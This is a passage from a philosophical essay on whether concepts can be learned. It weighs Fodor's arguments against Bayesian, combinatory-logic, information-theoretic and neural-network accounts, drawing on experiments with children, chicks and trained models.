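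Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue that people come up with new ideas by making random changes to their current ones and recombining parts of them. If so, Deigan's account could apply to people. But if most children who play with magnets end up with much the same concept, luck can't matter as much as it does in drawing a numbered ball. Deigan could answer that being sure to reach a thought eventually is different from being able to think it now. That seems right, but it applies equally to the learner that works through formulas in a fixed order. The better reply to Fodor is therefore that neither learner has the concept until it has built it, whether by chance or in a fixed order.

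### What the models take for granted

In *Concept learning in a probabilistic language-of-thought*, Colombo (2023) accepts Perfors's distinction and thinks it shows that the circle is not vicious. He is more concerned that modellers have a lot of freedom in choosing primitives, and often choose them without evidence from evolution, the brain or psychology. But they usually state these choices openly, so other researchers can test them more easily than the assumptions built into a neural network. Colombo thinks it is still an open question whether models with a language of thought explain concept learning better than models without one.

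Poth's *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* (2023) argues that Fodor's criticism also applies to Bayesian models, and adds that the models do not explain why their symbols mean anything. Its main example is Fei Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning. The model's size principle implies that a child who hears "fep" used for three Dalmatians should conclude that it means Dalmatian and not dog. Xu and Tenenbaum derived the candidate categories from adults' ratings of how similar things are, but adults already have the concepts that the child is supposed to be learning. The model explains how a child might choose between DALMATIAN and DOG, but not how either became a candidate.

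Poth suggests drawing the content of hypotheses from perception. On this approach, which the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed, a colour is a point in a space of hue, saturation and brightness, and a colour concept is a region of that space. RED covers a large region and CORAL RED a smaller one inside it, so a few examples of coral red favour the smaller region.

The space is fixed in advance, so the objection about support applies to its regions too. But this approach gives a better answer to Fodor's argument about "flurg". A subject could register the accepted cards as a cluster of points and draw a boundary round them without already having the concept GREEN, because perceiving hue does not require a concept of any particular colour. It is much less clear how this would work for NOT or SEVEN, which do not correspond to regions in any obvious perceptual space.

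Xu gave Fodor a different answer in 2011. She wrote that if concepts are merely mental tokens, cognitive scientists should work on a theory of belief fixation instead. This is sensible advice for studying questions such as what infants conclude from balls drawn out of a box. But it leaves Fodor's question unanswered, because a child who sees a zebra can easily create a new token, and the hard part is explaining how that token comes to mean zebra.

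### Giving names to combinations

People can remember more when they group items into chunks, as they often do with telephone numbers. Rule and Piantadosi argue that chunking lets people gain concepts they could not previously express. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot express a concept that takes six. If it names two combinations of three symbols each, it can express the six-symbol concept by combining the two names.

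The creature in the world of eight kinds of object can show how much difference this makes. If it can combine only five symbols at a time, RED AND CIRCLE AND SMALL just fits, and it can pick out only 40 of the 256 collections. It cannot pick out the things that have at least two of its three features, because the shortest formula for them has nine symbols:

(RED AND CIRCLE) OR (SMALL AND (RED OR CIRCLE))

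Now suppose the learner gives the name BOTH to RED AND CIRCLE and the name EITHER to RED OR CIRCLE. It can then think BOTH OR (SMALL AND EITHER), which has five symbols. These two names let it pick out 55 collections instead of 40. If it kept naming combinations, it could eventually pick out all 256, because it can build any formula in steps of at most three symbols.

For a mind with limited memory, then, naming combinations can add hypotheses to the support. Conditioning on examples cannot do this, but examples can show which combinations are worth naming. Naming also helps a learner with unlimited memory. If the prior halves with each symbol, the nine-symbol formula starts with a prior of 1/512 and the five-symbol version with 1/32, so the creature needs less evidence to accept the shorter version. The drawback is that the creature then has more symbols to choose from whenever it builds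 a formula.

Fodor held that thinking with a complex symbol uses all its parts at once. If the creature can use BOTH without also using RED and CIRCLE, BOTH counts as a new primitive by that test, although it means the same as a formula the creature already had. The same could be true of many words. People may have built CONVINCE from CAUSE and BELIEVE and now use it as a single unit, which would explain why experiments have not found that "convince" takes more effort to process than "believe".

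### Library learning

Some computer programs learn by storing reusable parts of their own solutions, a method called library learning. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is one example. Suppose a program has learned to double every number in a list and to add one to every number in a list. Both solutions contain a routine that applies an operation to each number in a list. The program stores this routine under a name and treats it as a primitive from then on. To square every number in a list, it then only has to combine this routine with squaring, so it has far fewer possibilities to search.

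People seem to do something similar when they learn arithmetic. Parab (2026) observes in *Towards a universal language of concepts* that someone who has the concept of addition can use it directly, without going back to the ideas about numbers and counting that it combines.

### Magic eggs and sticks

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested whether people build new concepts out of ones they have just learned. In short animations, a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touched a stick made of segments, and the stick changed length. In the main version, the stick's new length was its original number of segments multiplied by the number of stripes, minus the number of spots.

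The 330 participants in the first two experiments saw three examples, wrote down what they thought the rule was and predicted what would happen to eight new sticks. They then did the same with three more examples, with the first three still on the screen. One group began with examples that showed only the effect of the stripes. Another group saw the two stages in reverse order, so the harder examples came first.

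By the end, both groups had seen the same six examples. The group that began with the stripes got 44.7 per cent of the predictions right, compared with 22.6 per cent for the other group and about 6 per cent for guessing. In the first group, 37.8 per cent wrote the correct rule, compared with 6 per cent in the second. Among those who worked out the multiplication in the first stage, 79 per cent later found the whole rule.

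Most people who began with the harder examples wrote down complicated rules, such as "the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than spots." After seeing the simpler examples, half of those people kept their complicated rule or made it more complicated.

A third group began with the stripes, but their next examples fitted two equally simple rules, either multiplying and then subtracting or subtracting and then multiplying. About a quarter of the group gave the first rule and only one person gave the second, as one would expect if people had stored the multiplication as a unit and then subtracted from it.

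They might also have preferred to treat the two effects as separate and add them up. To test this, Zhao and colleagues ran two more experiments with 240 new participants, some of whom saw the subtraction before the multiplication. If people only reused what they had learned first, this group should have given the rule that subtracts before it multiplies. Only five of the 126 people did, while about 9 per cent still gave the original rule. The order mattered, since 25 per cent gave the original rule when the multiplication came first, but people also seem to have preferred to add effects together.

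The researchers compared participants' answers with several computer models. The best one stored its favoured hypotheses and their parts, reused them as primitives, and allowed for people revisiting earlier examples. Rational Rules, which has fixed primitives, could not reproduce the order effect. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that a learner that keeps only a small pool of candidate hypotheses is also sensitive to order, so order effects alone do not show that people store chunks.

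The experiments show that learning in stages affects which concepts people find, but not that chunks let people think anything they previously couldn't. The rule combines only five symbols (stripes, times, segments, minus and spots), and the participants presumably knew how to multiply and subtract. Those who missed the rule would probably have understood it immediately if someone had told them.

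### Was Fodor right to ignore limits on memory?

Chunking increases a mind's practical expressive power, which is what it can express with the memory and time it has, but not its expressive power in principle, which is what it could express with unlimited memory and time. When the creature named BOTH and EITHER, its practical power grew, but the number of collections it could express in principle stayed at 256. Rey made a similar distinction in his reply to Carey.

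Fodor's argument was about minds with unlimited resources, but he knew about practical power when he wrote *The Language of Thought*. According to Rule and Piantadosi, he accepted that a mind with more memory might be able to express more concepts, and he made a similar point about the benefits of learning a natural language. However, he thought that learning was unlikely to change such limits, and that they were theoretically uninteresting anyway.

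The first of these reasons is not a good one. After the creature names BOTH and EITHER, it can still combine only five symbols, so its memory has not improved, but it has learned to express more with those five.

The second reason is better. Ignoring limits on memory is often useful, and the main argument for a language of thought does so in its premise that people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. Fodor was also right that practical power cannot explain where SWEET comes from, because chunking cannot supply the concept to a creature that starts without it.

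But limits on memory matter to whether people learn concepts. A mind with unlimited memory and time could consider every formula in its language, so it would never need to search for one or name it. Fodor ignored these limits, and with them most of what makes learning difficult for actual people. If a formula is too long for someone to hold in mind, they cannot combine it with their other concepts, as the generality constraint requires, so they don't yet have the concept it expresses. If they come to have it by building and naming its parts in response to evidence, it is reasonable to say they have learned it.

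The number of everyday concepts people could learn this way depends on how many are built from simpler ones. CARBURETOR, for example, might consist of named chunks that contain other named chunks, through many levels. People would find such a concept hard to define, even though it had parts, because they would rarely need to unpack it. To show that CARBURETOR is like this, someone would have to work out the whole sequence from the primitives up, and philosophers' trouble defining "paint" suggests that this would be difficult.

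## How small could the innate stock be?

If CARBURETOR consists of named chunks inside other chunks, there must be a bottom level. Classical empiricists expected it to contain copies of sensations, and Jackendoff and Pinker expect concepts such as CAUSE. It might instead contain only simple computations, none of which is a concept. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with how a computer stores the letter A as a string of ones and zeros, which are not letters. DACHSHUND might likewise have parts that are not concepts, which they call subconceptual.

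On this view the innate stock could be tiny, because logicians have known since the 1930s that a couple of simple operations can be combined to carry out any computation.

### Two rules that are enough

Moses Schönfinkel, Haskell Curry and John von Neumann each invented a system called combinatory logic. It has two basic symbols, S and K, and one rule for each:

- K x y → x
- S x y z → x z (y z)

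K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, gives the third to each of the other two, and applies the first result to the second. The inputs are themselves expressions containing S's and K's. Writing x z means applying x to z, and one reads from the left unless brackets say otherwise. For example, S K K returns whatever input it gets:

S K K x → K x (K x) → x

Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, gives expressions that behave like the basic concepts of logic. TRUE is K K, FALSE is K, and NOT is S (S K S) (K K). Applying NOT to TRUE should give FALSE, and it does:

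1. S (S K S) (K K) (K K) is NOT applied to TRUE.
2. The rule for S turns this into (S K S (K K)) (K K (K K)).
3. The rule for S, applied inside the first bracket, gives (K (K K) (S (K K))) (K K (K K)).
4. The rule for K, also inside the first bracket, gives K K (K K (K K)).
5. The rule for K returns the first input and drops the rest, leaving K, which is FALSE.

Applying NOT to FALSE gives K K, which is TRUE. The two rules contain nothing about truth or negation. The expression for NOT counts as negation only because of what it does to the expressions for TRUE and FALSE, in line with inferential role theories.

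*A Structural Approach to Reversible Computation* (2011) sets out the standard theorem that combinatory logic is universal, meaning that its operations S and K can together compute any function on whole numbers that a computer program can. Logicians have also found single operations from which one can build both S and K, so one symbol is enough.

### A learner that starts with S and K

Piantadosi wrote a program that learns by finding expressions of this kind. The program receives facts, such as that winter comes after autumn and spring after winter. It has to assign an expression to each season and to "the season after" so that applying the expression for "the season after" to the one for autumn yields the one for winter, and so on. In one solution, autumn is K, winter is K K, and the other expressions are longer.

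Many assignments fit the facts, so the program prefers short expressions that reach their result in few steps. In the underlying theory, each symbol and each step halves an expression's prior probability. This also lets the learner deal with expressions that never finish running. An expression still running after 1,000 steps has a prior of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the learner can safely drop it.

For counting, the program learns from three facts: "two" comes after "one", "three" after "two" and "four" after "three". It finds an expression for "next" that lengthens any expression it is applied to, with nothing cancelling out. Each application therefore produces a new expression, and the series continues past "four" without end. Other facts lead the program to a different "next". For the seasons, it learns one that cycles, and for a language with only "one", "two" and "many", it learns one that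 stops at "many".

Piantadosi offers this as a possible answer to Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield's question about what keeps children from learning a system like Jan's, in which the numbers repeat. The endless series is the best solution the program finds from the facts it was given. However, the program has learned only the structure of the count list. It could not use that to work out how many cups are on a table, which children learn to do between the ages of two and four.

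In another test, the program learned which poles of two magnets attract each other, and that one of the negative poles attracts a new object. Given only that fact about the object, it assigned the object the same expression as the positive poles, and so predicted the rest of its behaviour. It also learned to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. It had seen at most four of each but could handle any number, though nothing guaranteed that it would reject wrong strings.

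Piantadosi concludes that a language of thought needs no innate meanings, "just innate dynamics". He thinks mental representations may resemble combinatory logic in a few important ways. He does not think brains literally contain its combinators S and K, and says it would be lucky if early logicians had hit on the right theory of a biological system.

### What the learner still needs

The program starts with much more than two symbols. Its facts are already divided into items and relations, so the learner must be able to tell autumn from winter and notice that the same relation holds between each season and the next. A child can observe that spring follows winter, but it is much harder to say what observation would give a child without negation a fact about NOT.

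The learner must also check whether an expression gives the right result. Piantadosi points out that no combination of S and K can test whether two finished expressions are the same, and suggests that richer systems of logic may be needed. In his program, the search procedure makes this comparison. A mind that learned this way would need some unlearned equivalent.

Having so few primitives also makes the search long. The expression for AND has seven symbols, and there are 20,134 expressions with seven or fewer. A learner looking for TRUE, FALSE, NOT, AND and OR all at once would have to consider about 3 × 10²¹ combinations. The program avoids most of this work by calculating some expressions from others, and Piantadosi does not claim that people search as it does. But the numbers support Margolis and Laurence's reply to Spelke that starting with fewer concepts does not lift the curse of a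 compositional mind.

There is little direct evidence that people build concepts from so few primitives. *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* suggests that young children's ability to combine functions could explain how they acquire complex operations with very little built in. Zhao and colleagues used combinatory logic in their model of the magic eggs, but only to join ready-made concepts such as the number of stripes, multiplication and the numbers from 0 to 3. They did this for convenience, so the experiment did not test whether people could have started without these concepts. Parab also objects that the expressions cannot be reused and have to be worked out again for each subject matter. People do reuse concepts, since someone who learns to count sheep can also count seasons.

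### Is there any expressive power left to gain?

Rule and Piantadosi use universality to make three claims against Fodor. The first is that human minds are universal and so have no expressive power left to gain. As evidence, they note that people learn programming languages and combinatory logic and can reason about how these systems behave. They think a less powerful mind could not do this. Alan Turing also based his theoretical machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper.

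This is close to Fodor's own view that learning cannot increase expressive power, and the disagreement is about what follows from it. Rule and Piantadosi quote Turing's 1950 discussion of the same puzzle. A learning machine seems paradoxical because its rules must determine from the start how it will respond to anything that happens to it. Turing answered that the rules that change during learning are less basic ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". A mind could likewise have fixed basic operations and still acquire most of its concepts.

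Being able to carry out a computation is also different from having a concept. Someone could work through the five steps from NOT TRUE to FALSE, taking them for a game with letters, and never think about negation. Rule and Piantadosi say they mean more than following rules mechanically, but their claim is about everything the mind does, including movement and perception, so the part of the mind that combines concepts could still be more limited.

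In *Simple Concepts and Meanings*, Pietroski and Icard propose a system of this more limited kind. Its basic way of combining concepts is only as computationally complex as propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT, but they show that small additions have large effects. They think the full system is still simpler than the lambda calculus, a universal system equivalent to combinatory logic. If they are right, a mind could be universal as a whole and its concepts could still gain expressive power.

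### What makes a computation about dogs?

A universal system can compute every computable function, but a computation does not determine what it represents. In Piantadosi's solutions, K represents FALSE when the program learns logic and autumn when it learns the seasons, while K K represents TRUE in the first case and winter in the second. *Curiosities and lore*, part of a university course book, gives a similar example from the lambda calculus, where FALSE and the number zero are the same expression. FALSE returns the second of its two inputs. Zero takes a function and a value and applies the function to the value zero times, so it also returns its second input.

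One could require every concept in a mind to have its own expression, as Piantadosi did when his program learned several subjects together. This would keep autumn apart from FALSE, but it would not connect K with autumn. If we move each expression to the next season, so that K stands for winter and K K for spring, all the facts about the seasons' order still hold. The same four expressions could equally stand for north, east, south and west. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* argues more generally that a computation does not determine which mathematics it carries out or which physical situation that mathematics represents.

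Piantadosi discusses Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a distant planet with a liquid that behaves exactly like water but is chemically different. People there have a concept of this liquid that plays the same role in their thinking as WATER does in ours, but refers to something else. Piantadosi suspects that the example reveals more about the word "meaning" than about how minds work. That reply is reasonable when the difference is hidden from everyone, but it does not help with the seasons, because a person who thought of winter whenever it was autumn would get things wrong.

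He accepts that his theory does not explain how its expressions connect with perception and action, and mentions theories like Block's, which add causal links to the world. On such a theory, the unlearned stock includes the senses and whatever connects them to inner expressions.

### Parts that are not concepts

Rule and Piantadosi's second claim is that every concept has some internal structure, even though the failure of definitions suggests otherwise. If the mind is a computation, concepts are computations too, and combinatory logic can express any computation as a combination of simpler parts. They add that concepts with no structure would be indistinguishable. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms differ because they contain different numbers of protons, and DOG and CAT must also differ in some way for a mind to tell them apart.

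Fodor could accept both points. The written words "dog" and "cat" differ in their letters, but the letters contribute nothing to what the words mean. He agreed that mental symbols differ in form but denied that the parts of DOG have meanings that combine to make its meaning. A computer scientist could describe DOG as a combination of S's and K's, but that does not show that anyone's mind builds it that way.

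The claim is more convincing for logical concepts. If we rearranged the symbols in S (S K S) (K K), the result would usually no longer behave like NOT, so here the parts do determine what the concept does. The parts also allow it to combine with other concepts. Rule and Piantadosi make a similar point with functions. Squaring a number twice turns 3 into 81, and subtracting one from it twice turns 3 into 1. "Do it twice" is the same in both cases, but the results differ because squaring and subtracting one have different internal structures. They think BLUE SKY and SKY BLUE differ because the structure of each concept acts on the structure of the other.

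This could also explain why philosophers have not managed to define "paint". The concept may be defined in terms of computations that people have no words for, so an English translation would lose much of the definition. Fodor's explanation was that the concept has no definition. The failed attempts fit both explanations equally well. Rule and Piantadosi make no strong claims about what the simpler computations are, so their explanation is hard to test for any particular concept.

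If concepts have subconceptual parts, Fodor's 1981 argument fails, because he assumed that learners can build new concepts only from other concepts. A learner can try out S (S K S) (K K) as the meaning of "not" by running it and comparing the results with the facts, without using NOT to describe what it is trying out. Rule and Piantadosi concede that this does not answer Fodor's 2008 argument, which does not depend on whether concepts have parts. To answer that argument, they rely on a new account of what it is to possess a concept.

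### How much of The Hobbit does a word processor have?

Fodor assumed that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. The third claim is that possession comes in degrees, which Rule and Piantadosi define as:

Degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c. R(c) is how much of that information the learner must still get from the environment to represent c. Both are in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

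They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which has about 489,000 characters. English spelling and grammar make many of these predictable, so specifying the text takes about 587,000 bits. In a program with only a keyboard, nearly all of that has to come from the typist. If another program also has an unlabelled button for each of the book's 19 chapters, the user only has to press the buttons in the right order. There are 19! (about 1.2 × 10¹⁷) possible orders, so picking one takes about 57 bits.

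| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share possessed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
| One button for each sentence | about 52,400 | 91% |
| One button for each chapter | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94 per cent for the sentence buttons, but 36,316 is the natural logarithm of the number of ways to order 4,850 sentences, so the figure in bits is about 52,400.

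All four programs have the same expressive power, because a user could type any text with the keyboard. They differ in how much of this book they already contain. Indigo buntings are near the bottom of the table. They need only a few observations of the night sky, so most of the information in their navigation system must already be there. A mind that started with a minimal set of universal primitives would possess almost none of CARBURETOR, and would need something like a class on car repair to learn it. Possession can even be negative. People may be so inclined to think of time and space in everyday terms that learning RELATIVITY takes more information than the concept contains.

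On this account, any experience that lowers R(c) is a form of concept learning, including what Fodor dismissed as belief fixation. In a Bayesian model, picking out a hypothesis with probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits of information. After the creature learning "flurg" saw three red circles, the probability of RED AND CIRCLE rose from 17 to 65 per cent, so the information needed to pick it out fell from 2.6 bits to 0.6, which counts as gaining two bits of the concept.

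But the probability of RED fell from 67 to 33 per cent, so the information needed to select RED rose from 0.6 bits to 1.6. Seeing three red circles would therefore have made the creature possess RED less. Rule and Piantadosi can say that possession depends on context and that RED became harder to select only as the meaning of "flurg". But the creature can think about red things as well as before. It has become less ready to take "flurg" to mean RED, which seems to be a different matter from whether it has the concept.

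### Does the total depend on the language?

The measure also needs a value for T(c), and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* describes a way of coding the lambda calculus in ones and zeros in which the standard expression for a number n takes 5n + 6 bits. The number 1,000 takes 5,006 bits in this code but only 10 in ordinary binary notation. The code may allow shorter programs for 1,000, but which numbers have short descriptions still depends on the code.

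Rule and Piantadosi reply that a known theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two universal languages, the shortest descriptions of a thing differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the thing is, because one can always add a program that translates between them. That difference matters little for a text of 587,000 bits, but for a concept that takes a few dozen bits, the translation program could be longer than the concept. One could also choose a language with a single symbol for CARBURETOR, which would make T(CARBURETOR) tiny, and a radical nativist thinks the language of thought is like this. Until someone establishes which language to use, we cannot use the measure to determine whether CARBURETOR is a large concept that people assemble or a small one they start with.

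### Two views of what people already have

Rey holds that a child possesses every concept her mind can express. If minds are universal, it follows that every newborn possesses every computable concept, including infinitely many that nobody will ever think of. Rule and Piantadosi agree with Carey that possession in this sense is empty. They think it turns the dispute into one about the words "innate" and "possess", and they recommend restating the question without them. On Rey's view, all four word processors possess *The Hobbit* equally. The information measure distinguishes the program with only a keyboard from the one with a button for the whole book, and someone could confirm that difference by reading their source code.

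Someone who agrees with Fodor could say that this changes the subject. His 2008 argument was about whether a person can think of something as green or triangular, an ability the person either has or lacks at a given time. Rule and Piantadosi measure how much help a mind needs to arrive at a representation. A person might need very little help to arrive at a concept and still be unable to use it yet, or sometimes need a lot of help with a concept they have had for years, as when someone struggles to remember the idea they were discussing yesterday. A nonrational process, such as a pill that rewired the brain, could also reduce R(c), so Rule and Piantadosi need their appeal to Bayesian inference to explain why the change counts as learning in ordinary cases.

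The measure is most useful for comparing theories of what infants start with, because it separates the number of primitives from the amount of innate information. A mind could have S and K as its only primitives and still contain a great deal of innate information, if it were born with many long expressions. Rule and Piantadosi say their proposal is compatible with core knowledge of objects, agents and number, and that it is an open question which primitives people have. They add that any information that does not come from the environment must come from the learner. If a child settles on the right meaning of "pour" after hearing it a few times, those few occasions cannot have supplied all the information in POUR, so she must have had most of it already. Some may have been innate, and she may have learned some earlier from watching milk, bathwater and sand.

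## Can neural networks acquire concepts and symbols that nobody built in?

Piantadosi's learner and the Bayesian models all start with symbols and rules for combining them, but an artificial neural network starts with neither. It consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs. Connectionists, who use such networks as models of the mind, think the networks show that general learning is enough to produce concepts. Nativists reply that much of the networks' success comes from their design and training data.

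### A network that separates animals from plants

At the Cognitive Science Society's 2005 symposium, the psychologist Timothy Rogers described a network that he and James McClelland had built. It had an input unit for each of eight things, including a canary, a robin, a pine and a rose, and one for each of four contexts, such as what a thing can do or what it has. Its output units stood for properties, and when given the inputs for "canary" and "can", the trained network was supposed to activate the outputs for moving, flying and singing, among others.

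The weights started as small random numbers, so all eight things produced much the same activity in the units between input and output. After each prediction, the program compared it with the right answer and changed the weights slightly to reduce the error. At first, teaching the network that canaries move made it predict that pines move too, which further training had to correct. But once the activity patterns for animals differed slightly from those for plants, facts about canaries generalised mostly to other animals, and the difference grew quickly. The network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally canaries from robins.

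Mandler described a similar order in infants, who she argued acquire the concept ANIMAL before DOG. She explained this order by innate spatial elements, whereas the network had no unit for animals. It did have units for moving and growing, and Rogers acknowledged that the results depend on which similarities the network can detect at the start.

To show that a network could go beyond those similarities, Rogers and McClelland trained another on four families of eight things each. The families shared no inputs or outputs, but the pattern of similarities among members was the same in each. The network learned similar representations for things from different families that had the same position in that pattern. Rogers argued that it had learned a structure that does not reduce to the features it started with.

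McClelland had said that a network can start learning about something before it has the concept, because the intermediate units develop their representations while they learn to produce the right outputs. In the closing discussion, Fodor called this "pragmatism with a computer", because in his view producing the right output is only a sign of being able to think about something. McClelland said he believed that what the intermediate units learn becomes what a person can think about. Fodor replied that nothing in the theory supported this belief.

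### The space of possible weights

Fodor's older argument seems to apply to networks too. As Rule and Piantadosi point out, a network's design fixes which weight settings are possible, and training selects one of them. At the symposium, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky said that something similar is true of every learner. One can always define a hypothesis space as all the states a learner could end up in, and say that the learner selected one of them. He thought this was a tautology, and that the interesting questions are what the space is like and how the learner moves through it.

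Fodor found this trivialising. He said that learning counts as hypothesis testing because it involves states with logical form, meaning states whose parts are arranged in a certain way. He added that connectionists ignore logical form.

If that is right, Fodor's circularity argument does not apply to networks. The argument applies to a learner that must state a hypothesis using the very concept it is trying to learn, and a network without logical form states no hypotheses. Fodor could still object that such a network does not acquire concepts, because its states cannot combine into thoughts. To answer him, a connectionist would have to show that networks can learn from the kind of experience children have, and that they develop something like a symbol with parts.

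### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The data were 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period.

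The model has one network for images and one for speech, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not. Nobody tells the model what any word refers to. When researchers gave it a word and four frames, it matched the word to the correct frame 61.6 per cent of the time for 22 common words, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

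The researchers also tested the model on pictures of single objects on a white background, which looked quite unlike the child's home. It scored 34.7 per cent on 64 words, so it generalised, but not very far. Some of its mistakes came from the child's own experience. For example, people mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, so the model associated the word with sand.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcripts to train separate models on data from three children. On a harder 41-word test, the best models for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera did not show. With about three and a half times as much data from the first child, accuracy on the original 22 words rose only from 57 to 63 per cent.

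In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Bowers objects that networks and children differ too much in training and learning resources for such results to count against innate knowledge. For example, the 2024 model made up to 400 passes through its shuffled data, whereas children live through each day only once.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, took up this objection by presenting the first child's recordings once, in order. Their method divides the video into episodes of about three minutes, learns from the images and from their pairing with words, and replays stored material as new material arrives. The table gives results from both studies on the 22-word test.

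| Study | Training | Correct (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | Repeated passes through the child's data | 61.6% |
| Vong and colleagues | The same, with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% |
| Vong and colleagues | The same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% |
| Vong and colleagues | CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Repeated passes through shuffled data | 57.3% |
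| Jiang and colleagues | One pass in order, without replay | 27.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | One pass in order, with simple replay | 36.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | One pass in order, with their full method | 43.4% |

A single pass can therefore teach a network some words, but only if the network can revisit what it has seen. The full method stored the equivalent of up to 60 per cent of the video. When the researchers cut the stored amount to 12 per cent, the best score fell from 45 to about 38 per cent, hardly better than simple replay. Children also remember and perhaps replay experiences, but nobody knows whether they keep anything like this much detail.

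These studies are good evidence that a general learner can connect common nouns with things it sees, without innate assumptions about what words mean. They are much weaker evidence that it can acquire concepts. Choosing the right picture for "ball" is a kind of sorting, and people can sort things without having a concept of them, as English speakers do with the sounds "r" and "l". A child who has BALL can also think that the ball is missing, or want a different one. Nobody tested the model for abilities like these, and Vong and colleagues put links between words and beliefs or intentions outside the scope of their study.

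### Raising networks like chicks

Scientists can match a network's experience to an animal's more closely when they control everything the animal sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* used data from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks chose between that object and a new one, seen from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them unfamiliar. They recognised their object from all 12.

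The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a simulated agent around inside, and trained networks on 10,000 images of what it would have seen. Five kinds of network then told the two objects apart 68.5 to 82.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. To read these judgments from the networks, the researchers used a separate program that they had trained with the right answers. In a later version without right answers, most of the networks they tried still responded differently to the familiar object.

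The results also show how much the design of a network can contribute. All five were convolutional networks, which detect the same visual features in every part of an image. Before training, one with 10 layers scored 60.1 per cent and one with 34 layers scored 76.1 per cent. The most successful training method raised the small network's score by 28.8 points and the large one's by 4.2. Nativists can therefore say that the large network had most of its ability before training. But the researchers also tested transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which do not have these assumptions about images built in. The transformers scored somewhat lower than the convolutional networks but still learned the task, and they did poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

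Some of the structure that convolutional networks start with may itself come, in animals, from general learning before birth. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. They trained the networks to form similar representations of images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other. After training, the early layers were sensitive to the orientation of edges and the later layers to shape, as in newborn visual systems. Untrained networks were sensitive to neither.

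This is a plausible account of how a newborn brain could get its organisation without genes specifying every detail. But it still relies on an innate contribution, because an animal's biology produces the waves, and the simulation used settings based on recordings from chicks. Sensitivity to edges and shapes is also much less than having the concept OBJECT.

### Can a list of numbers have parts?

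Networks represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi and colleagues argue that human concepts may take this form too. The distance between two vectors can represent how similar two things are, so vectors can explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a chicken does. The paper draws on vector symbolic architectures, which combine vectors using simple arithmetic, to show that vectors can also form structured thoughts.

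A small example shows how this works. Suppose a mind has vectors for two people and for the two roles in loving:

- ANJI = (1, 1, 1, −1)
- BRYCE = (1, 1, −1, 1)
- LOVER = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- LOVED = (1, −1, 1, −1)

The system puts a person in a role by multiplying their two vectors place by place, and it forms a thought by adding the results. "Anji loves Bryce" is LOVER × ANJI + LOVED × BRYCE, which equals (2, 0, −2, 0). "Bryce loves Anji" equals (2, 0, 2, 0), so the two thoughts are different even though they are built from the same four vectors.

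The system can also work out who does the loving. Multiplying (2, 0, −2, 0) by LOVER gives (2, 0, 2, 0). To compare this with a person's vector, it multiplies the two place by place and adds up the results, which gives 4 for ANJI and 0 for BRYCE. (With only four places, some vectors coincide by accident, but this is very unlikely with the thousands of places that practical systems use.)

Smolensky had proposed a related scheme, and Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to it in 1990. A sentence about Anji contains the word "Anji", whereas the vector for ANJI can be recovered from (2, 0, −2, 0) but is not actually present in it. They argued that parts that are not present cannot affect what the mind does next. They also pointed out that a network could have a vector for one of the two thoughts but not the other, so the scheme does not explain why people who can think one can also think the other.

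The first objection seems too strict. If a system reliably recovers ANJI from the thought and uses it, the thought's structure affects what happens next, whether or not the symbol was explicitly present. The second objection is more serious. A system that can multiply and add any of its vectors can form both thoughts, but the example builds those operations in, so it matters whether networks can learn them.

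Vectors would also make it easier to understand how someone could gain a new primitive. A learner could form a vector for zebras by gradually moving a point to the right place, without building it from the vectors for other concepts. The space of possible points is fixed in advance, but, as with the regions of Poth's colour space, a learner can be able to reach a point without already having the concept there.

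### Variables that nobody programmed

Recent experiments have found signs that networks can learn to use variables, which hold different values while the same operation applies to all of them. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Satchel Grant, Noah Goodman and McClelland trained networks to read a series of items and then produce the same number of responses. Nobody told the networks to count. The researchers looked for a pattern of activity that acted like a stored number, then transferred it from one run to another to test whether the network's output changed accordingly.

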